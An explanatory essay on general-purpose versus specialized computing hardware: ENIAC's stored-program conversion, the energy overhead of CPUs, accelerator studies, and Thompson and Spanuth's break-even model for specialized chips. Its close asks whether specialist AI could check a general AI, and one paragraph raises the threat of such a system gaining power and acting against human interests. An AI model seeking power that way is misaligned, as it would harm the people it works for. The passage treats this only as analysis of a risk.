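# General-purpose versus special-purpose computing hardware as a precedent for general AI

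## General-purpose and special-purpose computers, and the question they raise about AI

A general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation it is programmed to do, given enough memory and time. A special-purpose computer has circuits designed for one calculation, or a narrow family of them, and does that work faster or with less electricity. Engineers have built both kinds since the 1940s and have changed their minds more than once about which to prefer. This history now interests people who forecast artificial intelligence, because AI developers face a similar choice between building one system that handles many tasks and building many systems that handle one task each.

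A chip is a piece of silicon covered with tiny switches called transistors. Engineers wire some of them into circuits that add or multiply, and others into memory that holds numbers for those circuits. A chip's workload is the mix of calculations that users give it and how that mix changes over time. A phone's workload moves between video, messages and maps within a minute, while a machine in a data centre may repeat one calculation for months.

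### One calculation on four kinds of chip

Neural networks, the software behind most current AI, consist largely of matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. The number in row 3, column 5 of the answer is found by multiplying each number in row 3 of the first table by the matching number in column 5 of the second, then adding up the products. If each table has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, the answer has a million entries and each entry takes a thousand multiplications, for a total of a billion.

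A central processing unit (CPU) runs any program by carrying out instructions one after another on a few powerful cores. When it multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, much of its work is overhead. McKenney (2017), in *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, gives the example of multiplying one row by one column. Besides the multiplying and adding, the CPU has to decode each instruction, add one to a counter, test whether the counter has reached the end, and jump back to the start of the loop. It also has to fetch numbers from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic. Designers reduce this delay with a cache, a small, fast memory next to the cores, but the cache takes up scarce chip area that could hold more cores. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, point out that the right split between cache and cores depends on the calculation,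 so the designer of a general-purpose chip chooses a compromise that works tolerably for many calculations.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is also programmable, but it does the same operation on many pieces of data at once. This suits the tables, because no entry of the answer depends on another. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a modern GPU has between 2,500 and 5,000 arithmetic units. The later journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock rate but does roughly 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle. NVIDIA, which sells GPUs, estimated in 2017 that one image-recognition network ran more than 35 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. A GPU is slower than a CPU on tasks that can't be split into parallel pieces. For every calculation, each of its arithmetic units also still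 has to read its inputs from a nearby store and write the result back.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture by loading a new configuration. It has small blocks of logic and a network of connections between them. For the tables, an engineer designs and loads a circuit of multipliers that feed adders, which processes the numbers without decoding instructions. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) explains that reconfigurable logic is slower and needs more components than the same logic in fixed gates. Manufacturers therefore build some fixed arithmetic blocks into FPGAs too.

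An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits fixed for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC for neural networks, and its core is a grid of units that multiply and add, 128 by 128 or, in recent versions, 256 by 256. To multiply two tables of numbers, the chip loads one into the grid and streams the other through it. Each unit passes its result directly to a neighbouring unit, so the grid does not need to access memory during the multiplication. Google Cloud acknowledges that a TPU cannot run a word processor, control a rocket engine or execute a bank transaction.

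Computing hardware ranges from flexible to fixed, and the differences are clearest when the task changes. A CPU needs only a new program. So does a GPU, but it offers an advantage only if the new task also splits into many identical pieces. An FPGA needs a new circuit design, which is loaded onto the same chip. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) assumes that an ASIC must be replaced every time the application changes. That assumption is too strict for the TPU, which *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) describes as designed for matrix arithmetic in general rather than for any one neural network. It does hold for the TPU when the new task doesn't rely on matrix arithmetic.

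Whether a processor counts as general-purpose depends on what it is compared with. Google Cloud calls the GPU a general-purpose processor because it compares the GPU with the TPU. The journal version of *The Decline of Computers* calls it the most common specialized processor because it compares the GPU with the CPU. Both are right. Engineers use the word "accelerator" for any processor, or part of a chip, that does one class of calculation faster or with less energy than a CPU, so the GPU and the TPU are both accelerators.

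Designing a chip and preparing its manufacture carries a large one-time cost, called the fixed design cost or non-recurring engineering cost, which the maker spreads over all the copies. For a chip with specialized processors, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* puts this cost at about $80 million with the leading manufacturing technology of 2018, and about $30 million with an older generation. An $80 million design cost adds $8 to each chip if the maker produces ten million, but $8,000 if it produces ten thousand. When the Japanese company Busicom came to Intel in 1969 for a calculator chip, Intel chose to design a universal processor and program it to act as a calculator. As Thompson and Spanuth recount, the resulting chip, the 4004 of 1971, could serve other customers with different software.

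### ENIAC and the stored program

In 1945, switching a computer to a different problem took a lot of work. A team at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, an electronic computer, for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. It could in principle do almost any calculation, but its main job was computing artillery tables. ENIAC had no program in the modern sense. Operators set it up for each problem by running cables between several dozen units and setting switches spread across them. One of the people who worked with the machine later compared this to building a new special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts each time. A first-hand recollection on Columbia University's computing history site describes thousands of wires per problem, which took several days to plug in and many more to check. Operators then ran the same problem for as long as they had data, and typically changed to another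 only once every few weeks.

The remedy was to store the instructions in memory as numbers and build the machine to read and execute them. John von Neumann described the design in a 1945 draft report on EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's two chief designers, defended it because it needed no cords or plugs, few switches, and much less time to set up, as quoted in Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014). An IBM team coined the name "stored program" in 1949.

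ENIAC offers something close to a controlled experiment, because the same hardware was used before and after a change in how it was programmed. In the spring of 1948 a group around von Neumann wired the machine one last time, so that its cables and switches carried out a fixed repertoire of 79 basic instructions. Users now entered programs on banks of knobs that the designers had meant for tables of numbers. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) gives the time for one addition as 200 microseconds in 1945 and 1,200 in 1948. The conversion also gave up parallel work, since most of the 20 units that could each add on their own became plain storage. Although the machine was now at least six times slower at adding, its users were delighted, and by August 1952 they had run around 75 different problems on the converted machine. In February 1949 somebody ordered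 a temporary return to the old wiring, to run ballistics calculations already set up that way. Von Neumann protested that the atomic energy programme needed the machine as it was, and the staff ignored the order.

The sixfold slowdown is a poor estimate of how much flexibility slows a computer in general, because ENIAC's hardware did not suit the new design imposed on it. EDSAC, a British machine of 1949 designed from the start for stored programs, took 1,500 microseconds to add. But it used about 3,000 vacuum tubes where ENIAC used almost 18,000, mostly because its type of memory needed fewer tubes.

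### What universality promises

The theory of general-purpose computers is older than the machines. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads a paper tape one square at a time. A table of rules determines what the machine writes or erases, which way it moves along the tape, and which state it enters next. Different tables make different machines. Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols, and described a universal machine that reads the string from its own tape and computes the same sequence as the machine the string describes. The universal machine can therefore compute anything a special-purpose machine of this kind can, given the right description and enough tape.

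It is doubtful how much this influenced the engineers. A column in Communications of the ACM brought to light lectures from 1945 which show that von Neumann knew Turing's work. They suggest that he valued it as a model of what machines can compute, rather than as a plan for building one.

Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that universal machines make it unnecessary to design new machines for new computing processes, "considerations of speed apart". He added that somebody must program the universal machine afresh for each machine it is to mimic. The competition between general-purpose and special-purpose hardware is almost entirely about the exception he made for speed. A laptop's CPU can do every multiplication that a TPU does, given enough memory and perhaps a very long time. People buy TPUs to save time, energy and money, and a machine's universality doesn't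 determine how much of each it uses.

### The engineering pattern as a hypothesis

Engineers who compare the two kinds of hardware tend to conclude that specialized chips do better on stable workloads and general-purpose chips do better on changing ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states that ASICs win at scale where the workload is stable and the volume high. *Energy-Efficient Hardware Acceleration of Whisper ASR on a CGLA* (2025) argues that chips tailored to particular neural networks adapt badly when algorithms change and become obsolete sooner. This argument favours the more general chip that the paper presents, so the paper is not a neutral source. Besides stability, *The Decline of Computers* lists parallel calculations, infrequent memory access and tolerance of low precision as traits that suit a task to specialized hardware.

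The rule applies beyond chips. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) notes that researchers in databases, networking and operating systems have repeatedly shown specialized software outperforming general software, yet Linux has remained a general operating system because building specialized ones takes money and effort. Whether a specialized device pays for itself also depends on how quickly the general one improves, not only on the number of copies sold. Around 1917, an American company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive a household's hand-powered appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. A century later, every appliance has its own motor. Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing went differently because universal processors, unlike universal motors, improved so quickly that specialized ones soon lost their lead.

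All this is still a hypothesis, and it is easy to shield from counterevidence by accident, because anyone can explain a specialized chip's failure afterwards by saying that its workload must have been changing. Testing the rule therefore requires measuring change separately from success. One useful measure is redesign time, the time from a change in the task to a working specialized device for the new task. Another is specialization gain, which is how many times better the specialized device does its task than a general device of the same period. Under the rule, specialized devices should win where the gain is large, the task stays stable for much longer than the redesign time, and enough buyers share the fixed design cost. Evidence against the rule would include a specialized device that succeeds at a task that changes faster than its makers can redesign the device, or a general device that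 wins a large, stable task without improving quickly.

### Three meanings of "general"

Carrying the rule over to AI requires some care with the word "general", which people use for at least three different properties.

The plainest meaning of "general-purpose" is the ability to do many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as systems that perform a variety of tasks and are not specialized for one function or domain. Tasks are hard to count, however, because the number depends on how finely they are divided. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a system used for "social media", which sounds broad, although a basic encryption algorithm serves far more purposes. The paper settles on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform.

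Being able to do many tasks is different from being able to learn new ones. A pocket multitool does many jobs but cannot learn another, while a bright apprentice may start with no skills and learn many. The safety report blurs this distinction when it counts models that predict the structure of molecules as general-purpose because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks. A CPU is fully general in the tasks it can do but has almost no ability to learn new ones. It takes on a new task when a programmer writes the program, which is what Turing meant by programming it afresh.

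The last meaning, being best at every task, is the one that misleads people in arguments, and the other two do not imply it. The CPU is the most general chip, yet it is slower than the GPU and the TPU at multiplying large tables of numbers. Chips are therefore good evidence that a machine can do everything and still be beaten at particular tasks. They are much weaker evidence about machines that learn, because ordinary chips do not learn. Here, general AI means one AI system that performs or learns a wide range of tasks, and specialized AI means a system built or trained for one narrow class of tasks. These definitions do not settle which kind performs better.

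Whether specialized AI systems outperform general ones matters a good deal for AI risk. One fear is that a single general AI could outdo people and their tools at nearly everything that brings power, from writing software to planning and persuasion, and then act against human interests. If specialists beat generalists in AI the way the TPU beats the CPU, such a system would face narrow rivals under human direction, each better than it is in its own field, and it may gain less power than feared. If changing tasks reward generality, it may gain more. A struggle for power might be such a task, because each side keeps responding to the other, and people who rely on specialists could fall behind while they redesign them.

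## Why a general-purpose chip uses more energy for the same calculation

In published comparisons, a chip's specialization gain ranges from almost none to more than ten-thousandfold. The gain arises mainly because the overhead of running a program on a CPU usually takes far more energy than the arithmetic, and a chip with a fixed task can skip much of that overhead.

Energy use also limits speed. A chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, so a phone chip has to stay near one watt and a server processor near a hundred. Power is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation, so a chip at its power limit can go faster only if each operation uses less energy. Horowitz argued in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014) that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, partly because engineers could no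 longer keep lowering the voltage.

### One addition inside a CPU

To add two 32-bit whole numbers, a CPU first fetches the instruction from a cache. It then decodes the instruction to identify it as an addition and find which registers (tiny stores beside the arithmetic circuits) hold the numbers. A modern CPU also predicts which instructions will follow and starts on them early, out of their written order where possible. It assigns spare registers so that results don't get mixed up, and a scheduler delays the addition until both inputs are ready. The CPU then reads the registers, adds the numbers, and writes the answer back.

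*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that an addition takes 63 femtojoules of energy in 28-nanometre technology, a generation of chip manufacturing. A complete add instruction on an ARM A-15, a processor of that generation, takes over 250 picojoules (250,000 femtojoules), so the instruction uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the addition itself.

Much of this overhead comes from circuits that speed up unpredictable programs. By the same account, a simple processor that runs instructions in their written order uses over 90% of its energy on overhead, and one that reorders them uses over 99.9%. The extra circuits are useful for running a web browser, but a circuit that only does addition doesn't need them.

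Designers can also spread the overhead of one instruction over many operations. NVIDIA's V100 GPU has an instruction that multiplies two small tables of numbers, which takes 128 arithmetic operations. Dally and colleagues estimate that 77% of the instruction's energy goes to arithmetic, rising to 87% for a later version with 1,024 operations. A chip built only to multiply such tables could therefore save at most 23% of the energy on that step compared with the first version, or 13% compared with the later one. Dally worked for NVIDIA, and the estimate leaves out the movement of data around the rest of the chip, where a dedicated design may do better. Still, it shows that a programmable chip can use nearly as little energy as a fixed one on an operation that its designers chose in advance.

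### A 500-fold gap in video encoding

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) studied how much of the gap designers can close without choosing the operation in advance. Their test task was compressing high-definition video in the H.264 format, which commercial ASICs already did. They started with a design of four simple general-purpose cores and customized it in steps, using ASIC performance as the target. To match the ASIC's speed, the unmodified design would have needed 500 times as much energy per frame and 500 times as much chip area as the ASIC.

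An H.264 encoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Most of a frame resembles the one before, so the encoder finds the part of an earlier frame that best matches each block, then stores the shift and any remaining differences. This search, called motion estimation, used 92% of the energy on the general-purpose cores. Predicting blocks from their neighbours and compressing the differences used another 6%, and the last stage, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, used just under 2%. Each instruction used about 140 picojoules, although the arithmetic itself needed less than one.

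The first upgrades were features that mainstream processors already had. One instruction could now work on 8 to 18 numbers at once, each core could carry out two or three operations per clock cycle, and common sequences of instructions became single instructions. The encoder ran 14 times faster and used a tenth of the energy, still 50 times as much as the ASIC. About 90% of the energy was still overhead, because arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers uses so little energy that even a dozen operations take less than processing the instruction that specifies them.

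The team then gave each stage its own storage and arithmetic circuits. The coarse part of the motion search got a grid of 256 units that compared a whole block with a candidate position in one clock cycle. Custom registers fed the grid and could shift the entire comparison image in one cycle, so the next comparison could reuse the pixels without going back to memory. This stage's energy use fell 200- to 300-fold from the starting point. The complete encoder now matched the ASIC's speed in a similar area and used about three times as much energy.

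The 500-fold gap therefore splits into factors of roughly 10 from broad improvements, 16 from circuits that suit this particular task, and 3 that remained after both. Hameed and colleagues calculated that if everything in the original cores except the arithmetic circuits had used no energy, the saving would have been only 20-fold. The rest had to come from arithmetic circuits that fit the size of the numbers and do several steps at once.

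The result may not count as a general-purpose processor. The team needed two or three special units for each stage, and they concede that some people would call this building an ASIC inside a processor. They argue that the processor around the units still runs software, so developers can change the algorithm later. They did not test how much the algorithm could change before the special units stopped being useful.

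*On "Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips"* is an unsigned critique on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It objects that nobody compared the quality of the resulting video. Quality matters because the fastest and highest-quality settings of x264, a leading software encoder, differ almost a hundredfold in energy use. The critique adds that the cores ran a poor encoder, which makes the gains from special circuits look larger than they would against good software.

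This weakens the factors of 500 and 3, which compare different encoders, and probably the factor of 16 as well. It does less to weaken the finding that overhead uses far more energy than simple arithmetic. The team also cited one comparison with better software, an encoder that Intel had heavily optimized. Even with shortcuts that made its compression 20% less efficient, Intel's encoder used about 500 times as much energy as the ASIC.

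### Four conditions for a large gain

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* lists four traits: parallel work, regular work, few memory accesses per calculation and tolerance of low precision. Each has a physical reason behind it.

If a task splits into many identical parts, one set of control circuits can direct many arithmetic units. Dally and colleagues' Darwin accelerator compares DNA sequences. One of its circuits does a step of the comparison in a single clock cycle, where a CPU needs 37, and running 4,096 of these circuits side by side makes the whole comparison about 4,000 times faster again. By contrast, the last stage of the video encoder has to process its data in sequence, and the first round of upgrades made it only 1.1 times as fast.

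Regular work repeats the same steps in a predictable order, so the designer can fix the path of the data in advance and leave out the circuits that predict and reorder instructions.

The energy used to access memory is harder to eliminate, because a specialized chip uses much the same amount as a CPU to fetch a number from outside the chip. According to the figures in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, adding two 8-bit numbers in 14-nanometre technology takes 10 femtojoules. Reading one such number takes 400 femtojoules from a small memory next to the adder and 32,000 from a separate memory chip, even if that chip is an energy-saving type.

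Some of the gain credited to specialized hardware comes from changing the method to suit the hardware, as happened with Darwin, which was built to align DNA sequences. Existing software first filters out unpromising matches between sequences, which takes many memory reads, and then aligns the few that remain. Fixed circuits for that method would have made it only four or five times faster. Darwin's designers therefore changed the method to filter far less and align 560 times as many candidates, since their circuits could do each alignment with almost no time or energy. The new method ran over 200 times faster than the old software.

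Low precision increases a specialized chip's advantage because small numbers need small circuits, and because the general-purpose chip's overhead is then larger relative to the arithmetic. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers with decimal fractions uses about 5,000 femtojoules, 500 times as much as the 8-bit addition, and a specialized chip needs that energy too. Hameed and colleagues expect that a processor doing ten such operations at once would already be close to the best possible efficiency.

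Motion estimation meets all four conditions. The encoder can test many positions at the same time, every test consists of the same subtractions and additions, each pixel can be reused in many tests once it is on the chip, and 8-bit numbers are precise enough. A bank's program that traces a disputed payment through a large database meets none of them. Each record contains the location of the next, so the program has to read them one at a time. Its next step depends on the record's type, nearly every step needs a new memory access, and the sums have to be right to the cent. A special-purpose chip for this task would spend most of its time waiting for memory, just as a CPU does.

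Few tasks fail so completely. The encoder's last stage is sequential and full of branches, and special circuits still cut its energy eightfold.

General claims about the size of the gain vary widely, partly because the authors had different tasks in mind. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2012), a white paper from the research community, gives a 100-fold gain in energy efficiency, but adds that nobody knew how to achieve it affordably for broad classes of applications. *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016) gives a gain of up to 10,000-fold, citing the video-encoding study. However, the 2011 version of that study reports a gap of little more than 700-fold at most for any stage.

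Darwin's advantage is even larger, as it uses 26,000 times less energy per step than a CPU. The CPU was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the program it ran did not use its parallel instructions, but it had the advantage of a much newer manufacturing process.

### The accelerator wall

Specialized chips have kept improving long after they first overtook CPUs. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue that most of this improvement came from better transistors rather than better chip design, and that specialized chips will hit a limit once transistors stop improving.

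To separate the two causes, they used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip can physically do, given its transistor size, area, clock rate and power limit. Then, for pairs of specialized chips, they divided the reported improvement from one to the other by the improvement the model predicts from transistors alone. The quotient, which they call the chip specialization return, reflects everything the transistors don't explain, such as better circuit layouts, algorithms and programming tools.

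Between late 2012 and 2016, for example, Bitcoin-mining ASICs improved 510-fold in calculations per second per square millimetre of chip. In the model, transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves about 1.7 for design. The table gives Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results and projections for four kinds of chip.

| Chips | Speed gain so far | Part due to design | Projected further speed gain | Projected further energy gain |
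|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining ASICs | 510× | 1.7× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |
| Video-decoding ASICs | up to 64× | below 1× in the fastest chips | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| GPUs drawing video games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| FPGAs running image-recognition networks | up to 24× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |

The video decoders are the most striking case. One of the later chips had about 36 times as many transistors as the 2006 baseline chip, and the fastest ones used their transistors slightly less effectively than the baseline did. Neural networks on FPGAs are the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute this to the field being young, with researchers still finding better algorithms, and they expect this source of improvement to level off too.

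By contrast, the first move to a specialized chip brings a large gain. The best mining ASICs did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as the CPU in the comparison. They also did 510 times as much as the weakest ASICs, so even the weakest must have done roughly a thousand times as much as the CPU. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for hardware researchers, explains why such a lead then stops growing. Mining repeats one fixed function, and once a designer has laid that function out sensibly, little remains to improve. Graphics chips improve by adding more parallel units, which takes more transistors, and power limits how many of those can run at once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff calculate that an 800-watt limit would reduce the potential speed of a very large 5-nanometre chip by about 70%.

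The same study simulated accelerators for 16 other tasks, from encryption to sorting, and the result was similar. Most of the speed came from splitting the work among more parallel units, and most of the energy savings came from better transistors.

The method's weak point is that the design share is whatever the model doesn't explain. Makers of specialized chips don't always publish transistor counts, so the study estimated the missing ones from the CPU and GPU data, and any error in those estimates gets counted as good or bad design. Such an error could turn a factor of 1.7 into 1 or 3, but it could hardly overturn a split of 307 to 1.7. The projections are less reliable. They assume that transistors stop improving at 5 nanometres, but manufacturers have since moved on to 3. Even under that assumption, the projections for video decoders range from 3 to 130.

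*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates the physical limit on the energy efficiency of chips built with CMOS, the standard way of making chips from transistors. It adds up the least energy that switching, wiring and leaking current must consume. Its central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023 for calculations on 4-bit numbers, though engineers may never get near that limit.

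The accelerator wall is also no reason to expect CPUs to catch up. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mostly measured specialized chips against earlier specialized chips, and CPUs also need better transistors to improve. If transistors stop improving, a mining ASIC will keep its lead over a CPU, but the lead will grow only as fast as designers find better circuits for a function they have already studied for years.

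## When a specialized chip repays its design cost

A chip with a large specialization gain can still be a bad purchase, because its buyers have to cover its design cost and general-purpose chips keep improving after the purchase. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* turns this trade-off into a formula for how many copies of a specialized chip its maker has to produce before the chip is the better buy.

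### The model

Thompson and Spanuth imagine a buyer who can spend a fixed sum on either one specialized chip or a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The series lasts T years. If a specialized chip costs four times as much as a general-purpose one, and the buyer replaces general-purpose chips every four years, T is 16. The better choice is whichever delivers more computing over T years.

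The specialized chip has a constant performance, Ps, so it delivers Ps × T in total. The general-purpose chips start at a lower performance, Pu, and improve by a fixed percentage each year. After t years their performance is Pu × e^(rt), where e is about 2.718 and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement. For an improvement of 8% a year, r is ln(1.08), or 0.077. Adding up this growing performance over T years gives Pu × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The specialized chip wins if its total is at least as large. Dividing both totals by Pu × T gives the condition

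Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The left side is the specialization gain. The right side is the average performance of general-purpose chips over the period, divided by their performance at the start. A specialized chip therefore has to beat the average of current and future general-purpose chips.

T depends on the two prices. Suppose both kinds of chip cost k dollars each to manufacture. The specialized chip also has to carry its share of the fixed design cost F, which is F/N if the maker produces N copies. For general-purpose chips, Intel's accounts suggest that the share of fixed costs is about as large as the manufacturing cost, so the total is 2k. With equal profit margins, the specialized chip costs (k + F/N)/(2k) times as much as the general-purpose one. Multiplying this by m, the number of years a buyer keeps a general-purpose chip, gives

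T = (m/2)(1 + F/(kN))

Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, F at $30 million (for a chip made with older technology) and k at $50, roughly what Intel spent on manufacturing per processor sold in 2015.

Take a specialized chip with 81,000 copies, at a time when general-purpose chips improve by 8% a year. The design cost comes to $370 per copy, so each chip costs $420, against $100 for a general-purpose chip. That is 4.2 times as much, and T is 16.8 years. Multiplying by 0.077 gives an rT of 1.29, and e^1.29 is 3.65, so general-purpose chips become 3.65 times as fast over the period. The condition is then (3.65 − 1)/1.29, or 2.05. The specialized chip has to be about twice as fast to be worth buying. (The paper prints 81,000 as the threshold for a 2-fold gain, although its formula gives about 84,000.)

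The table shows the published thresholds, along with the value of T that the formula implies for each.

| Specialization gain | Copies needed at 48% a year | T | Copies needed at 8% a year | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 16 years |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 47 years |
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 17 years | 15,000 | 84 years |

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. At 48%, general-purpose chips catch up with a 2-fold lead in less than two years and with a 100-fold lead in less than twelve. At 8%, catching up takes nine years and sixty years, respectively. In the fast period, a specialized chip with a 2-fold gain had to be cheaper than a general-purpose chip as well as faster, since it costs only $80 when a million copies are made. These conditions were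 hard for makers of specialized computers, and many lost to ordinary microprocessors in the years of fast improvement.

N is the total number of copies across all buyers, so a small field can fall short of the threshold even if its calculations suit special hardware. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of climate modellers, a small community that still does most of its work on standard chips. Cloud computing companies can help such users by designing a chip and renting it out to thousands of customers.

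### How sales and improvement feed each other

General-purpose chips improved so quickly partly because so many people bought them. Sales paid for research and factories, which led to better chips, and these attracted new buyers who paid for the next round. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories in the decade to 2017. By one estimate, processors had become about 400,000 times faster since 1971.

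Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could run each generation of chips faster without making it hotter. When this stopped, the yearly improvement in processor speed on a standard set of test programs fell from 52% between 1985 and 2005 to 22% afterwards.

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle then reversed. Owners of personal computers had less reason to upgrade, and by 2016 they were replacing their machines every five or six years instead of every four. The cost of a leading factory had been rising by 11% a year, to about $7 billion, while the chip market grew by only 5% a year. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002 to four by 2016, and one of those soon dropped out. Each buyer who switches to a specialized chip takes away revenue that would have funded improvements to general-purpose chips.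 Slower improvement then makes specialized chips more attractive to the next buyer.

The universal home motor of 1917 never started such a cycle. Powerful motors stayed expensive, so no single design could drive both a 4-watt hand-held fan and a 1,400-watt blender at a reasonable price. In the model, r was close to zero, so the right side of the condition falls to about 1 and a specialized product only needs to be better for the same money.

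The reverse cycle has been weaker than the paper predicted. The paper expected manufacturers to slow down new generations dramatically within about ten years, but in 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was still promising gains of the usual size, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. The paper also assumed that specialized chips would mostly use older technology and so contribute little to the cost of advanced factories. But the big cloud companies plan to use TSMC's new 2-nanometre technology by 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025). NVIDIA is adopting it even sooner. Buyers who switch from CPUs to specialized chips can therefore still help pay for the factories that make better CPUs.

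### How much CPU improvement slowed

The rates of 48% and 8% come from a US government price index, and both are open to question.

*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) lists the same figures as yearly falls in price, adjusted for quality. If the price falls by 48%, a dollar buys 1/0.52 times as much, an improvement of 92%. At that rate, a chip with a 100-fold gain needs about 152,000 copies instead of 83,000 to repay its design cost, and a chip with a 2-fold gain doesn't repay it at any volume. The later figure hardly changes, because an 8% fall in price is an improvement of 8.7%.

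The index behind the 8% figure has a different problem. It tracked the price of each chip model over time, which worked while Intel cut the prices of old models whenever better ones appeared. Intel largely stopped doing so between 2003 and 2006. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of a $182 processor from 2015 that Intel replaced in 2017 with a faster one at the same price. An index that only tracks each model's price misses that improvement.

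Byrne and colleagues built an alternative index from test scores and the prices of newly introduced chips. It fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013. The index suggests almost no slowdown because it tracks the price of a given level of performance, and Intel charged steeply for speed. In the regressions for those years, a chip that was 1% faster cost about 3% more. On these figures, the buyer in the model, who spends the same amount on every new chip, would have gained only about 20–25% in performance a year, which fits the 22% from the standard test programs.

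Adams and Sawyer's data suggest an even lower rate. The average test score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11.5% a year.

At 22% a year, the formula gives a threshold of about 280,000 copies for a 2-fold gain and 39,000 for a 100-fold gain. At 11.5%, the thresholds are 126,000 and 21,000. The slowdown was therefore real and helped specialized chips, but the threshold for a 2-fold gain probably fell from the published figure of a million copies by a factor of four to eight, rather than the paper's factor of twelve.

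### Testing the other assumptions

Based on interviews with hardware experts, Thompson and Spanuth assume that specialized and general-purpose chips cost the same to make. They acknowledge that small production runs raise the cost of specialized chips, while the chips' smaller size lowers it. The assumption matters most when general-purpose chips improve quickly. If the specialized chip costs $75 to make instead of $50, the threshold for a 2-fold gain rises only from 84,000 to 90,000 copies when general-purpose chips improve by 8% a year, but from one million to almost six million when they improve by 48% a year.

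The assumption that the specialized chip never improves is harder to justify. The journal version defends it on the grounds that a buyer who eventually replaces the chip will get a newer one made with the latest manufacturing technology, and will then face the same choice again. That is reasonable when T is three years, but the formula gives a T of 84 years for a 100-fold gain at 8%, and nobody keeps a chip that long.

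Suppose instead that the buyer retires the specialized chip after eight years, and that the task can be split among several general-purpose chips. If the maker produces 15,000 copies, each costs as much as 20 general-purpose chips, which is enough to run ten side by side for eight years and replace them all once. The specialized chip then has to be about 14 times as fast as one general-purpose chip, rather than the roughly 100 times required by the original formula. With 81,000 copies, the required speedup rises from about 2 times to 2.9 times. The original formula therefore overstates the speedup needed for rare chips that offer huge gains and understates it for common chips that offer small ones.

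It also assumes that buyers keep replacing general-purpose chips every four years, even when the new ones are hardly better. If they wait six years, the general-purpose option becomes cheaper, and the threshold for a 2-fold gain at 8% rises to about 135,000 copies.

The basic thresholds also leave out the cost of rewriting software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate this at $11 a line, assuming a programmer writes five lines an hour, a rate that predates AI coding tools. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million to the fixed cost, which makes little difference. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would add $500 million, if it could run on a specialized chip at all. A 2-fold gain at 8% would then need about 1.5 million copies. Buyers who have already switched to a specialized chip may also stay with it to avoid rewriting their software again, even if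 general-purpose chips start improving quickly again.

### Design costs since 2018

In the formula, the number of copies needed is proportional to F/k, the design cost divided by the manufacturing cost per chip. In the original example, this ratio is 600,000.

Design costs have risen. TrendForce puts the cost of developing a chip with 28-nanometre technology, a cheap older generation, at about $50 million. If nothing else changes, that raises every threshold by two-thirds. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for checking that the design works.

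Manufacturing costs have risen too, but by much less. SemiMedia reports an IBS estimate of $85 for each 2-nanometre Apple chip. With a design cost of $725 million and a manufacturing cost of $85 per chip, the thresholds rise 14-fold. At 8% a year, a 2-fold gain needs about 1.2 million copies and a 100-fold gain about 210,000.

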